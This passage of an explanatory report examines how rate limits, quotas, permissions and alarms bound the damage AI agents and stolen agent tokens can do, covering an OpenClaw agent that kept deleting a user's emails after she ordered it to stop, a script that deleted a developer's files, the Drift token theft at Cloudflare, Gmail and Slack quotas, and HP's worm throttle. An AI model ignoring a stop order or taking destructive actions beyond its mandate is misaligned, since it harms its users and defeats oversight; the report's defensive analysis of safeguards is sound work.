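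For Yue, the time to stop determined how many emails left the inbox. Gmail's quotas did not prevent the agent from removing emails at the rate it did, but that rate was slow enough that about 150 of the 200 would have stayed if her order at 6:01 had ended the run. For the developer, *S* set the limit on the damage, because the script deleted everything it could reach before the agent reported the problem. A better stop command would have saved those files only if something had also raised an alarm within seconds.

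The screen estimates assume that an agent deletes one item every 19 seconds. At that pace, it would need more than ten days to delete all 48,218 files. With the faster 2.5-second steps discussed earlier, it would delete about 96 emails or 41 files in the same periods.

These estimates don't apply if the agent uses buttons that act on many items at once. Anthropic's *Clean up promotional emails* describes how its browser agent finds marketing messages and lists them for the user to review and delete in bulk.

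A screen agent would probably also have deleted the mirror as a whole folder rather than file by file, which it could have done within a minute or so in File Explorer, Windows' file manager. But File Explorer normally removes a junction without deleting the files it leads to, and it moves local files to the Recycle Bin by default, whereas scripts usually delete them outright. File Explorer's handling of deletions would then have protected the project however fast the agent worked, much as the 48-hour delay in Railway's dashboard protected data.

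### What a collection of incidents can show

Both accounts come from the people affected. Yue wrote under her own name and published a screenshot, and OpenClaw's code supports part of her story. The evidence for the file deletion is weaker. The developer's Reddit post is no longer available, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the number of lost files. The press coverage adds little because the story goes back to that one post. InternetUA summarises the TechRadar article *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), and SC Media UK also credits TechRadar.

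Incident databases can add errors of their own. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports, in an AI-written summary, that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The entry listed under AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* describes only an attempt to delete them. Someone counting completed deletions would include the case if they used the OECD database but might leave it out if they used the AI Incident Database.

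Larger collections of cases don't show how often agents cause damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, but it doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong. If the cases came from a million runs, about one run in 5,300 caused damage, compared with one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Cyera also sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, though that doesn't make the cases false.

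Publicity also affects which cases people hear about. According to Fortune (2026), Yue was the most talked-about person at Meta for one day in February, in large part because of her job. Someone who stops an agent after three wrong deletions has much less to tell, so collections of reported cases probably understate how often watching an agent works. They also omit slow mistakes that nobody has noticed yet, which may be more common with screen agents. The number of reported cases therefore can't show which kind of agent does more damage.

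Individual cases are better evidence of how a safeguard can fail than of how often it does. One well-documented incident is enough to show that a stop message may not stop an agent, and OpenClaw's developers could fix the problem without knowing how common it was. To measure how common it is, companies that run agents would have to publish figures from their logs, including the total number of runs, how often users tried to stop one, and how many more actions the agent completed after each attempt.

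## Bulk copying with a chat agent's stolen access, and Slack's limit on reading

Copying leaves the original data in place, so the owner sees no change, whereas Summer Yue could see her emails disappearing. In August 2025, attackers used access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, to copy customer records from hundreds of companies. They exported the text of support cases at Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, in less than three and a half minutes, and Cloudflare heard about it six days later.

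### People using an agent's tokens

Drift, a chat agent from the software company Salesloft, talks with visitors to a company's website. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, the cloud service where they keep customer records, using an access token for each company's account. Attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat intelligence group. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that may have been affected. The attackers claimed to have taken 1.5 billion records from 760 companies, according to TechRadar, which traces the stolen tokens to a break-in at Salesloft's code repository in March.

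People did this by sending their own commands to Salesforce with the Drift chat agent's tokens. They didn't trick the agent into doing it, so Drift was hijacked only in the sense that attackers had taken over its access rights.

Cloudflare (2025) used Drift to let website visitors contact the company, but the stolen credential let the attackers list every type of record in its Salesforce account, count its customers and users, and export support cases in bulk. A website chat agent probably doesn't need to export every support case, so narrower permissions could have reduced the loss without making Drift less useful.

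### Cloudflare's timeline

Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from its logs. Times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | The attackers first log in |
| 13 August, 19:33 | They begin to retrieve some case data |
| 14 August, 11:09 | They look up the account's API limits |
| 16 August, 19:28 | They count the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 | The bulk export starts |
| 17 August, 11:15:18 | The bulk export ends |
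| 17 August, 11:15:42 | They delete the record of the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's Salesforce tokens for all customers |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft alert Cloudflare |

The export took 202 seconds. Cloudflare hasn't published the number of cases, so outsiders can't calculate how many were copied per second. A screen agent that opened one case every 19 seconds, the pace Reflex measured, would have copied 10 in the same time.

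The attackers used a single bulk job, a batch call that reads data instead of deleting it. Nobody had a realistic chance to interrupt the job once it started, but by then the attackers had been in the account for four and a half days. An alarm at the first login would have given Cloudflare 21 hours before they took any case data, and much longer before the bulk export. Cloudflare now advises other companies to watch for logins from unfamiliar places as well as for large exports.

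The attackers checked the API limits three days before the export. Cloudflare believes they wanted to know how much they could do without being detected. Honest developers look up the same limits to keep jobs from failing halfway, so the lookup would have been weak grounds for an alarm. But because intruders can check the limits first, a company can't count on them revealing themselves by hitting one accidentally.

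A limit could still have slowed the attackers down, but it would have had to be very strict. An export 100 times slower would have taken about five and a half hours. At 1,000 times slower, it would have finished on the evening of 19 August, the day before Salesloft revoked the tokens. The attackers could also have started earlier if they had known the job would take days.

The companies that ran the services raised the alarm. Salesforce (2025) told customers that its security teams had detected unusual activity involving the Drift app. Salesloft then cut off Drift's access to every customer's Salesforce account, three days before Cloudflare knew it had a problem. But the software company Elastic received no warning, and found that the attackers might have had access to one of its email accounts only because it investigated after the theft became public.

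### Why copying is harder to notice and reverse

People soon notice a deleted database, as they did at PocketOS, but copying records leaves the originals in place, and every program that uses them keeps working. The only sign is in the logs, where it can be hard to spot because agents routinely read records. An alarm therefore has to detect reading in unusual amounts or from an unusual place.

An attacker can also remove some of the evidence. The attacker at Cloudflare hid the most obvious trace by deleting the export job, but Larsen and colleagues found that the underlying logs survived.

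Delayed deletion doesn't help against copying, so *u* is zero. The owner can only make the copy less useful. Larsen and colleagues believe that the attackers mainly wanted credentials, and saw them search the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys. Cloudflare searched the same data, found 104 of its own API tokens that customers had pasted into support cases, and replaced them all. It found no sign that anyone had misused them, but its full investigation began eight days after the export, which gave the attackers ample time to use a token. Cloudflare also can't replace a customer's name, phone number or description of a problem the way it can replace a token.

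Copying is less harmful than deletion in one respect, because the business can carry on, as Cloudflare did without an outage. But protection against copying has to work before or during the theft, so permissions, caps on batch size and rate limits on reading matter more.

### Slack's limit of 15 messages a minute

Less than three months before the Drift thefts, Slack, a workplace chat service owned by Salesforce, introduced an unusually strict limit on reading messages. Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) describes the limit, which covers the two API commands that read a channel's messages and a thread's replies. An app under the limit can use each command once a minute and get at most 15 messages each time. Other apps can make at least 50 requests a minute and get up to 1,000 messages each time.

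The limit covers only some of the apps that other companies sell.

| Type of app | Limit since 29 May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sold outside Slack's official Marketplace, new installation | 1 request a minute, 15 messages |
| Sold outside the Marketplace, installed earlier | Unchanged |
| Approved for the Marketplace | Unchanged |
| Built by a customer for its own use | Unchanged |

These are the current rules, which Slack has changed more than once. In an earlier version of its notice, Slack planned to extend the limit to existing installations on 2 September 2025. It later moved the date to 3 March 2026, then dropped the plan. Slack's *Clarifying rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) exempted customers' own apps only if they existed before 29 May, whereas the current notice exempts all of them.

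The next table shows how long it would take to copy 100,000 messages from one channel. Slack's *conversations.history method*, the manual page for the first command, recommends requesting at most 200 messages at a time, so the second row is more typical than the first of an app that follows Slack's advice. The figures for people and the screen agent assume that ten messages fit on a screen.

| Method | Messages per minute | Time for 100,000 messages |
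|---|---|---|
| App under the old limit, 1,000 per request | 50,000 | 2 minutes |
| App under the old limit, 200 per request | 10,000 | 10 minutes |
| Person scrolling one screen every two seconds | 300 | 5.6 hours |
| Screen agent, one screen every 19 seconds | 32 | 53 hours |
| App under the new limit | 15 | 111 hours |
| Person reading every message (20 words each, 240 words a minute) | 12 | 139 hours |

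The new limit cuts an app's reading speed from 50,000 messages a minute to roughly the pace of a person reading each one, which is slower than the screen agent. Slack's notice covers only the two API commands, so the limit wouldn't slow an agent that scrolls through Slack's ordinary window.

Slack's limit also caps the number of messages in each request, so it reduces both *b* and *r*. Gmail instead sets a quota in units, and some kinds of request use more units than others.

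According to Slack's *Rate limits*, each app has a separate allowance in every workspace (a customer's account). Someone who stole one app's tokens for 700 workspaces could therefore read a total of 10,500 messages a minute, or more than 15 million a day, even though each customer would be better protected than before.

### How the limit would work in a similar theft

The Drift attackers had access to Cloudflare's Salesforce account for at least seven days before Salesloft revoked the tokens. In seven days, an app under Slack's new limit can read about 151,000 messages from a workspace by repeating one command. That would be everything in a workspace of 100,000 messages but only 1.5 percent of one with 10 million, so the limit protects large archives much better than small ones.

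The limit might not apply to a stolen token, though, because Slack exempts apps listed in its official app store, the Marketplace. Drift was listed in Salesforce's equivalent, AppExchange, until Salesforce removed it after the thefts. With a Marketplace app's tokens, a thief could copy 10 million messages in as little as three hours and 20 minutes.

Slack reviews apps before it lists them, partly to check that they ask only for the data they need. A Slack help page describes this as a "moment-in-time review" that doesn't include inspecting the code and is followed by regular audits. These checks can keep out dishonest developers and apps that ask for too much, but they don't prevent someone from later stealing an honest developer's tokens, as happened to Salesloft. The exemption makes sense if the main danger is an untrustworthy app, but much less sense if it is a stolen token.

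### Security or Slack's own AI business

Slack gives security as its reason. Its notice says the two commands are meant to let an app read a comment or a thread, but an unvetted app could use them to take large amounts of sensitive conversation. A copy can also get around Slack's access controls, for example if it lets people search private channels they don't belong to. Kurt Kemple, Slack's senior director of developer relations, linked the change to AI agents in a July 2025 question session that Slack hosted on Reddit. He said developers were suddenly building many more agents and had begun to use the commands heavily for bulk copying.

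Critics suspect a commercial motive. Abbott (2025), in *Buyer beware*, argues that the limit gives Slack control over which AI tools customers can use on their own messages. Abbott writes for Zulip, a competing chat service, and has an interest in making Slack look bad, but the suspicion isn't limited to competitors. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025), a legal summary, reports that many in the industry think Salesforce wants to use Slack conversations for its own AI products. APIs You Won't Hate's *About Slack's new rate limits* also interprets the change as an attempt to keep the data away from outside language models.

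Some of the criticism was wrong or is now out of date. Abbott and the newsletter both write that the limit affects tools customers build for themselves, but the current rules exempt those tools.

The timing supports the critics, because Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) announced the limit together with Slack's own alternative, a search API that lets approved AI tools look up messages without copying them. Slack also changed its terms of use to forbid apps from exporting messages in bulk or keeping permanent copies. Glean, which sells AI search across all of a firm's applications, complained that this limited its customers to the quality of Slack's search.

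However, Slack hasn't shut out rival AI products altogether. *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agent Claude Tag now works inside Slack, and that some Salesforce staff worry it competes with their company's agents. This weakens the claim that Slack wants to keep rivals out, but is consistent with Slack wanting them to depend on its interfaces.

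The exemptions don't show whether Slack acted for security or to weaken its rivals, either. If security were the only concern, Slack would have little reason to exempt an unvetted app because a customer installed it before 29 May, and a company trying only to weaken its rivals wouldn't have exempted those installations. Both motives probably played a part, but they don't affect how long a thief would need to copy the messages.

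Abbott suggests that Slack could instead warn users about unreviewed apps and require a workspace owner to approve them. That would give customers more choice, but it wouldn't slow down a thief. Companies had knowingly connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, and the attackers used the access this gave it.

### What the limit costs search and backup tools

Some legitimate products stopped working properly. The AI company Dust had been copying customers' Slack messages so that its agents could search them, and it found the new limit too low to keep the copies up to date. It suspended the feature for new customers and deleted the connections of customers who had installed or reconnected the app after 29 May. The customer-support tool Plain now ignores replies in threads that began before a customer added it to the channel, according to its *Slack Integration Update*.

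Dust also warned customers with older installations not to reconnect the app, because the lower limit would then apply to them. This is a drawback in a security measure, because a company that suspects someone has stolen an app's token should disconnect the app and reconnect it with a new token, as Cloudflare did with its own integrations. Under Slack's rules, reconnecting could make the app almost useless.

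The search API that Slack suggested as a replacement was in a closed test when the limit took effect, and Slack (2025) announced only a limited release in October. The API suits an AI agent that needs a few relevant messages to answer a question, but not a backup, which needs every message.

Backup tools can't avoid the limit by joining the Marketplace, because Slack's guidelines list apps that export or back up messages as unsuitable. An app can ask Slack to send it new messages as people post them, up to 30,000 events an hour, so the reading limit mainly affects old messages. At 15 a minute, a newly installed backup app would need 231 days to copy five million of them.

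A firm with its own programmers can get around this limit by building an internal app, which can copy the same five million messages in under two hours. Other firms can use Slack's export tool, but Abbott reports that exporting private channels and direct messages requires Slack's approval and a plan costing $15 per user per month. The limit therefore mainly burdens smaller firms that would rather buy a backup tool than build one.

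Slack has also limited internal apps by mistake. Slack's *Trouble with custom apps* (2025) describes a faulty update on 26 September 2025 that applied rate limits to customers' own apps for about three hours. The apps returned errors, and Slack was investigating that afternoon.

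## What Gmail's quotas allow an agent to do in a minute

Google's limit covers every command in the Gmail API, while Slack's covers two commands for reading messages. Each Gmail command uses a set number of *quota units*, and Google limits how many units an app can use each minute on one user's mailbox. Apps registered since May 2026 get 6,000 units a minute, enough to send 60 emails or permanently delete 120,000.

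### How a rate limiter counts

The usual algorithm for rate limits is the *token bucket*. (A token here is a unit of allowance, not an access token or a piece of the text a model reads.) The bucket holds up to *B* units and refills at *R* units per second. Each request removes a set number of units, and if too few are left, the service refuses the request or makes it wait. An app can use at most **B + R × t** units in *t* seconds, because the bucket starts with at most *B* and gains at most *R × t*.

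Suppose a bucket holds 100 units (*B*) and refills at 10 units per second (*R*), and each deletion uses one unit. A script that has been idle can delete 100 items at once and then 10 per second, for a total of 150 after five seconds and 700 after a minute. The initial burst accounts for two thirds of the deletions at five seconds but only a seventh at one minute. Lowering *B* therefore helps most when an alarm goes off within seconds, while lowering *R* helps most when nobody looks for an hour. *B* also limits the size of a single request, because a request that needs more than *B* units can never run.

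Other services count usage in time windows. A fixed window resets every minute, so an app limited to 6,000 units per minute can use 6,000 in the last second of one minute and another 6,000 in the first second of the next. A sliding window prevents this by always covering the previous 60 seconds. Google's *Usage limits* describes a sliding window for Google Calendar.

A refused request usually delays a job without ending it. Google's *Resolve errors* advises developers to have their programs wait longer after each failure before trying again. Macro's *Getting Rate Limited for Fun and Profit* describes an app that copies a new user's whole inbox and retries each refused request after 60 seconds, by which time the limit has reset. A mistaken script that retried in the same way would also finish its work, but later.

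Macro's developers also found that while the copying used up the allowance, the app couldn't send an email or mark a thread as read. Someone trying to restore messages through an app would have the same trouble if a runaway job in that app was still using up the allowance.

### The price of each action

The next table uses the quota units that Google listed for each API call in May 2026. The last column shows how many messages one app can affect in one mailbox per minute if it does nothing else.

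| Action | Units per request | Requests per minute | Messages per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a message | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Read a message | 20 | 300 | 300 |
| Move one message to the trash | 20 | 300 | 300 |
| Permanently delete one message | 10 | 600 | 600 |
| Move up to 1,000 messages to the trash | 50 | 120 | 120,000 |
| Permanently delete up to 1,000 messages | 50 | 120 | 120,000 |

The batch calls need the identifier of every message, so an agent has to list the messages first. One listing request uses 5 units and returns up to 500 identifiers. Finding and deleting 1,000 messages therefore uses 60 units, and the most an agent can delete in a minute falls to 100,000. *Gmail API batchDelete*, a guide by Muhammad from the email-software company Nylas, calculates that deleting 25,000 messages takes 50 listing requests and 25 batch deletions, or 1,500 units, a quarter of one minute's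 allowance.

If each request takes a fifth of a second and the script makes them one after another, 200 listings and 100 deletions take a minute. Longer network delays could slow the job below the rate the quota allows. Summer Yue's agent removed about 50 emails a minute, which would have used a sixth of the quota even if each removal had counted separately.

Permissions offer better protection than the quota does. The batchDelete call, which permanently deletes messages in bulk, works only if the user has given the app full access to the mailbox. With a narrower permission called gmail.modify, the app can move messages to the trash but can't permanently delete them. According to Google's *Method* page for batchDelete, a successful request returns an empty reply, so the reply can't reveal that a script has selected the wrong messages.

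### Why permanent deletion is so cheap

Google describes a quota unit as an abstract measure of "Gmail resource usage" and says the per-user limit helps share capacity fairly. One request that deletes 1,000 messages probably burdens the servers far less than 1,000 separate requests, so a low unit count makes sense for that purpose.

As a measure of harm, Gmail's quota units are close to backwards. Moving one message to the trash uses 20 units, while permanently deleting it uses 10. In a batch, either action uses only 0.05 units per message. A cautious agent that moves messages to the trash one at a time runs out of units after 300, whereas a careless one that permanently deletes them in batches can empty the mailbox.

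Quota units are a poor measure of damage for other operations too. Creating a Gmail filter uses 5 units, but the filter can send all future mail from a customer to the trash, so it keeps doing damage after someone stops the agent. In Google Drive, emptying the trash uses 50 units, the same as editing one file, however many files the trash contains.

Google's newer tools for AI agents sometimes count actions differently against quotas. These tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents, and run on *MCP servers*, which pass an agent's requests to the service. On the Calendar server, deleting an event uses 10 units and every other action uses 1. Google gives no reason for the difference. With a limit of 600 units per user per minute, an agent can delete only 60 events a minute, but it could still ruin 600 by overwriting their times and guest lists.

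Google's *Usage limits* page for the Google Docs API lists separate limits of 300 reads and 60 writes per user per minute. An agent can therefore read documents more often than it can change them.

### A quota that counts messages and weights permanent loss

A quota meant to limit damage would deduct points for every message in a request, and more points if nobody can get the message back. Suppose people restore 95 percent of the messages that an agent wrongly puts in the trash and none of those it permanently deletes. By the damage formula, putting a message in the trash then does a twentieth of the expected harm of permanently deleting it, so trashing a message could use 1 point and permanently deleting it 20.

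In this invented scheme, each user has a token bucket that holds 5,000 points and refills at 500 points per minute. The next table shows what happens to a 100,000-message mailbox if an agent wrongly starts clearing it.

| Time until the agent stops | Gmail's quota, permanent deletion | Weighted quota, permanent deletion | Weighted quota, move to trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100,000 | 275 | 5,500 |
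| 10 minutes | 100,000 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 1 hour | 100,000 | 1,750 | 35,000 |
| 1 day | 100,000 | 36,250 | 100,000 |

The scheme would also block a request to permanently delete 1,000 messages, because that would take 20,000 points and the bucket never holds more than 5,000, which limits a batch to 250 messages. An agent left unsupervised for a whole day would still cause heavy losses, and preventing them would require a limit on the total.

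A user who really wants to move 25,000 messages to the trash would wait longer under the weighted quota, but the wait is bearable. The first 5,000 go at once, and the rest take 40 minutes, during which the job can run in the background. People already have to wait for large bulk changes on Gmail's own website. Macro shows a Gmail banner that says such a change will be finished "in a few minutes".

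Permanently deleting the same 25,000 messages would take sixteen and a half hours. Few people need to do this, since Gmail deletes old messages from the trash anyway, but a firm with a legal duty to destroy records might. The service could let that firm's administrator approve the job in advance. Alternatively, as Muhammad recommends, the firm could put the messages in the trash now and have a second job delete them a week later. A weighted quota could encourage this by counting only one point for deleting a message that has already spent a week in the trash.

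The weights are the scheme's weakest part. The 95 percent is a guess, and it would be far too high for a user who never looks in the trash. The scheme also counts an old newsletter the same as the only copy of a signed contract, and counting messages can't correct for that difference.

It would also need to count all of a user's apps together. Gmail gives each *project* (a developer's registration with Google) its own 6,000 units for each user, so two apps from separate projects with access to the same mailbox can use 12,000 between them. One project can use 1.2 million units per minute across all its users, so a thief who stole an app's access to many mailboxes could clear 200 of them at full speed at once.

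### Sending limits that apply to the screen as well

Gmail limits the total number of messages an account can send through the API, the Gmail website and ordinary mail programs. According to Google, a paid Google Workspace account can send at most 2,000 messages in any 24 hours, and a trial account can send 500. An account that reaches its limit can't send anything for up to 24 hours, and Google doesn't raise these limits on request.

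An API agent sending 60 messages a minute would reach the daily limit of 2,000 in 33 minutes. The screen agent in the earlier spam example needed four 19-second steps per message, so it would send only about 1,140 in a day. With 2.5-second steps, it would reach the limit in five and a half hours, so the limit matters more as screen agents get faster.

Google also counts recipients. Otherwise an agent could easily get around the limit on messages, because one message can go to 500 people outside the organisation. An account can write to at most 2,000 different outside addresses a day, whichever interface the agent uses. An agent could reach that limit with four messages, which would use 400 units through the API or take a screen agent about five minutes if it pastes in the addresses.

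After a user exceeds the limit, the API can take several minutes to start refusing messages. An agent sending 60 a minute could submit another 300 in five minutes. Google warns, however, that a success response from the API during this period doesn't mean Gmail sent the email.

### What changed in May 2026

Gmail's limit used to be higher. Google raised it to 250 units per user per second, or 15,000 per minute, in January 2015, according to its *Gmail API release notes*. On 1 May 2026 Google began to introduce the limit of 6,000 and changed how many units it takes to read a message or move one to the trash. Reading a message used 5 units, according to Nylas' *Gmail Quota exceeded error / 429 response*, and now uses 20. The number of units for batchDelete stayed the same.

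| Messages per minute, one app and one user | Earlier limit | Projects created since May 2026 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one at a time | 3,000 | 300 | 10 times |
| Sent | 150 | 60 | 2.5 times |
| Permanently deleted in batches | 300,000 | 120,000 | 2.5 times |

Copying 100,000 messages one at a time used to take at least 33 minutes and now takes more than five and a half hours, about as long as a person would need to scroll past that many messages in Slack. An app can copy them faster by reading whole threads, because reading a thread uses 40 quota units no matter how many messages it contains.

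The new quotas are part of Google's "standardized model for agent tools and APIs", which also covers Calendar and Drive. Google (2026) announced the model together with the MCP servers, citing the risks of "large-scale agentic actions", in particular API abuse and large amounts of data leaving Workspace unintentionally. Google expected fewer than 1 percent of active developers to need more than the standard quotas.

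Older projects kept their existing quotas for at least 60 days. Developers could still ask for an increase, but Google said that later in 2026 they would need a billing account first, and that it would charge for usage above a daily threshold. For Gmail the threshold was 80 million units per project. This wouldn't limit an agent working in a single mailbox, because it can use at most 8.6 million units a day.

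Google settled the details on 24 November. It slows down projects that exceed the fixed limits of the free Standard Tier. Projects that need more can join the Scaled Tier, which will start charging on 1 April 2027. Older projects with higher limits keep them until that date, then drop to the standard limits unless they join the Scaled Tier. Firms that use a project only internally can ask for higher API quotas without joining, much as Slack exempts apps that customers build for themselves.

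### Safety or cost

The larger cut to the reading quota fits Google's stated worry about data leaving Workspace, but bulk reading also uses a lot of server capacity, so Google might have made the cut just to save money. The cut would slow a theft like the one at Cloudflare, though a thief could still copy a large mailbox overnight.

Other parts of the model are easier to explain by cost. The units still measure the load on Google's servers, and customers can pay to exceed the standard limits, which doesn't make a mistaken agent any safer. Google says in its November announcement, *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026), that the tiers give developers a more predictable way to get higher quotas and keep its infrastructure reliable. Parekh (2026), in *Google Puts a Toll Gate on AI Agents*, treats the change as an opening bid in a negotiation over who gets paid,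 and gives the price as $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests. If Google charged the higher price for batchDelete, permanently deleting 120,000 messages would cost six cents.

Charging for higher limits does help safety in one way, because the great majority of developers never ask for more and so keep the low ones. The Standard Tier also allows each project only 5,000 free requests a day to an MCP server. Google presents this cap as part of its billing, but it limits damage too. An agent that changes one Drive file per request would have to stop after 5,000 files, which it could reach in five minutes at the permitted 1,000 writes per minute.

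The quotas look like a way to manage load and charge heavy users, though they also give some protection against bulk copying. Google doesn't seem to have aimed to protect against mistaken deletion, since it didn't change how many quota units the most destructive call uses.

Much of the burden falls on heavy users with legitimate work. In *Question/Feedback regarding New Quota Limits*, a specialist who moves firms' email between systems complains that 80 million units allow only 3.2 million imported messages a day, and asks Google to base quotas on the number of employees. Netskope's *Bring Your Own Project (BYOP) for Google Apps* tells customers of its security scanning to create their own projects because they can no longer all share one provided by Netskope.

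Google's restrictions on what agents can do may prevent more damage than its quotas. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, reports that from 1 February 2027 Google's terms will require tools driven by an AI agent to go through its Workspace MCP servers. According to Google's *MCP Reference*, the Gmail server lets an agent search and read mail, write drafts, and label one message or thread at a time. It has no command for permanent deletion and no batch call. Tools for sending email exist, but Smith found that Google reserves them for approved partners.

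The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports a backlash from business customers and developers, who say the new controls could make it harder to build agents. An email assistant that can't send email is less useful. The rule is also only a contract term, which a thief with a stolen access token would ignore. Unless Google also blocks such calls technically, anyone whose token gives full access to a mailbox can still delete a thousand messages with batchDelete, using only 50 quota units.

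## Slowing software on purpose: HP's virus throttle and Amazon's server tool

Gmail's quotas slow an agent doing its job just as much as one emptying a mailbox, because both use the same commands. In 2002 and 2003, researchers at HP Labs built a limit that interfered far less with ordinary use. It delayed about 2 percent of their trial users' connections, nearly all by a second or two, and stopped a real computer worm in a quarter of a second. In 2017, Amazon added two limits to one of its internal tools after a mistyped command shut down part of its cloud for more than four hours.

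### How the virus throttle works

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another with little or no human help. *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) reports that the SQL Slammer worm infected an estimated 75,000 machines in 30 minutes in January 2003. Antivirus programs mostly recognised worms by their signatures, which are distinctive pieces of code. An expert had to identify each signature first, and a fast worm could spread widely before that happened.

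In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson proposed a throttle based on a machine's behaviour. An infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. A healthy one contacts new machines much less often and tends to return to those it has used recently. The throttle therefore limits only connections to new machines. This stops an infected computer from passing a worm on, though it doesn't prevent the initial infection.

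The throttle keeps a list of up to five recently contacted machines and checks every outgoing connection against it:

1. If the destination is on the list, the connection goes ahead at once.
2. If the destination isn't on the list but the list has a free place, the connection also goes ahead, and the destination joins the list.
3. Otherwise the connection waits in a queue. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the front, together with any others to the same machine, and that machine replaces the oldest one on the list.
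4. When 100 connections are waiting, the throttle blocks all further ones.

If the queue is empty and the list is full, the throttle drops the oldest machine from the list each second. A user who opens one new website per second therefore never waits.

In IT World Canada's *Time to 'throttle' computer viruses*, Williamson compares the throttle to a bucket with a hole that lets out one drop a second. Normal traffic drips in no faster than it drains, so the bucket stays empty, but a worm adds hundreds of drops a second. Token buckets like Gmail's hold unused allowance instead of waiting requests.

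### How soon it stopped the worms

Twycross and Williamson released Nimda, a real worm, on an isolated network. They also wrote a harmless test worm with an adjustable speed and adapted the throttle to the kind of traffic SQL Slammer sends. *Virus Throttling* (Williamson, Twycross and colleagues, 2003) adds results for slower versions of the test worm.

| Worm | Attempts per second | Time until the throttle blocked it | Connections it made first |
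|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 2 | 106 s | 104 |
| Test worm | 5 | 26.5 s | 25 |
| Test worm | 20 | 5.4 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 60 | 1.4 s | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 s | 1 |
| SQL Slammer | 850 | 0.02 s | 0 |

The slower worms' times follow from how fast the queue grows. If a worm makes *n* attempts a second and the throttle releases one a second, the queue grows by *n* − 1 a second and reaches 100 after about 100 ÷ (*n* − 1) seconds. That gives 100 seconds for two attempts a second and 5.3 seconds for 20. The fastest worms filled the queue sooner than the formula predicts, probably because they sent their attempts in bursts.

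The throttle hardly affected ordinary users in a two-month trial with three people. Of about 82,400 connections, 97.9 percent went through without delay. The longest delay was five seconds and happened once. The delays added up to about 35 minutes, but the users didn't notice any of them. The queue never held more than five connections, a twentieth of the threshold of 100.

A limit of one new machine a second is strict, but it rarely delays users because they seldom contact new machines faster than that. For email, Williamson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of about 20 recent addresses and allowing one new address every ten minutes, or 144 a day. Google's limit of 2,000 outside addresses a day is about 14 times as high, partly because it also covers people's regular correspondents. Slack's reading limit makes no exception for routine use, so it also disrupted search and backup tools.

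The method fails where ordinary work looks like an attack. Williamson and colleagues acknowledge that web crawlers and network scanners would be difficult to throttle, because they contact many different machines at high speed. An agent whose job is to update every customer record would pose a similar problem.

### The queue as an alarm

A rate limit alone would have cut Nimda from about 432,000 connection attempts an hour to 3,600 connections, but the worm would have kept spreading until someone noticed. The throttle detects a fast worm without anyone having to notice, because it queues connections instead of refusing them and the length of the queue reveals the infection.

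This kind of alarm can go off before the damage is done, because the throttle counts connections that haven't been made yet. When it blocked Nimda, 100 attempts were waiting and only one had got through. The alarm in the earlier example went off only after an agent had spoiled 100 records.

The throttle also blocks the machine automatically and can then alert a person, whereas Citigroup's alerts relied on staff to respond. In the damage formula, the limit lowers *r*, the queue shortens *Tn*, and the automatic block reduces *Ts* to almost nothing.

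*Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Jung, Schechter and Berger, 2004) combines a limit on how fast a machine may contact new machines with a separate detector. The detector looks for failed connections, which pile up when a worm scans for machines to infect. Without the limit, a worm could send thousands of requests before enough connections had failed for the detector to identify it.

### Slow worms and unprotected machines

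Slower worms reached more machines before the throttle blocked them. The test worm reached 104 machines at two attempts a second but only one machine at 60 attempts a second. At 1.1 attempts a second, a worm would make about 1,000 connections over 17 minutes before being blocked, according to the formula. A worm that makes only one attempt a second never builds up a queue and can contact 86,400 machines a day.

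Williamson and colleagues accept this weakness because other defences have time to deal with a slow worm, which is reasonable if those defences exist. Against a slow agent, the defences would be people checking its work or a daily comparison with a backup, and many firms have neither.

A worm could also switch the throttle off, as some viruses had begun to do with antivirus programs. Williamson and colleagues propose moving the throttle into the network, for example to the outgoing mail server. The equivalent for an AI agent is to put the limit in the service it uses, since an agent that controls its own computer could remove a limit set on that computer.

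The throttle works well only if most machines have it. On a test network of 16 machines, the Nimda worm infected every machine in about 20 minutes when none had a throttle, and it didn't spread when all of them had one. Throttling half of the machines didn't slow it, because a single unprotected machine can keep infecting others. Throttling 12 of the 16 slowed it at least threefold. Similarly, if a firm throttles its API but lets agents connect directly to the database, the agents can bypass the throttle.

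### Amazon's outage of 28 February 2017

HP's throttle guards against programs that repeat an action many times, whereas Amazon's problem was a single command that affected too many servers. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) describes how that command disrupted S3, the company's main storage service, in its Northern Virginia region.

Staff were investigating why S3's billing process was running slowly. At 9:37 am Pacific time, one of them followed an established procedure and entered a command to remove a few servers. One input was wrong, and the tool removed a larger set that supported two other parts of S3. One, the *index*, records where every object in the region is stored, and S3 needs it to read, list, save or delete anything. The other, the *placement* system, allocates space for new objects.

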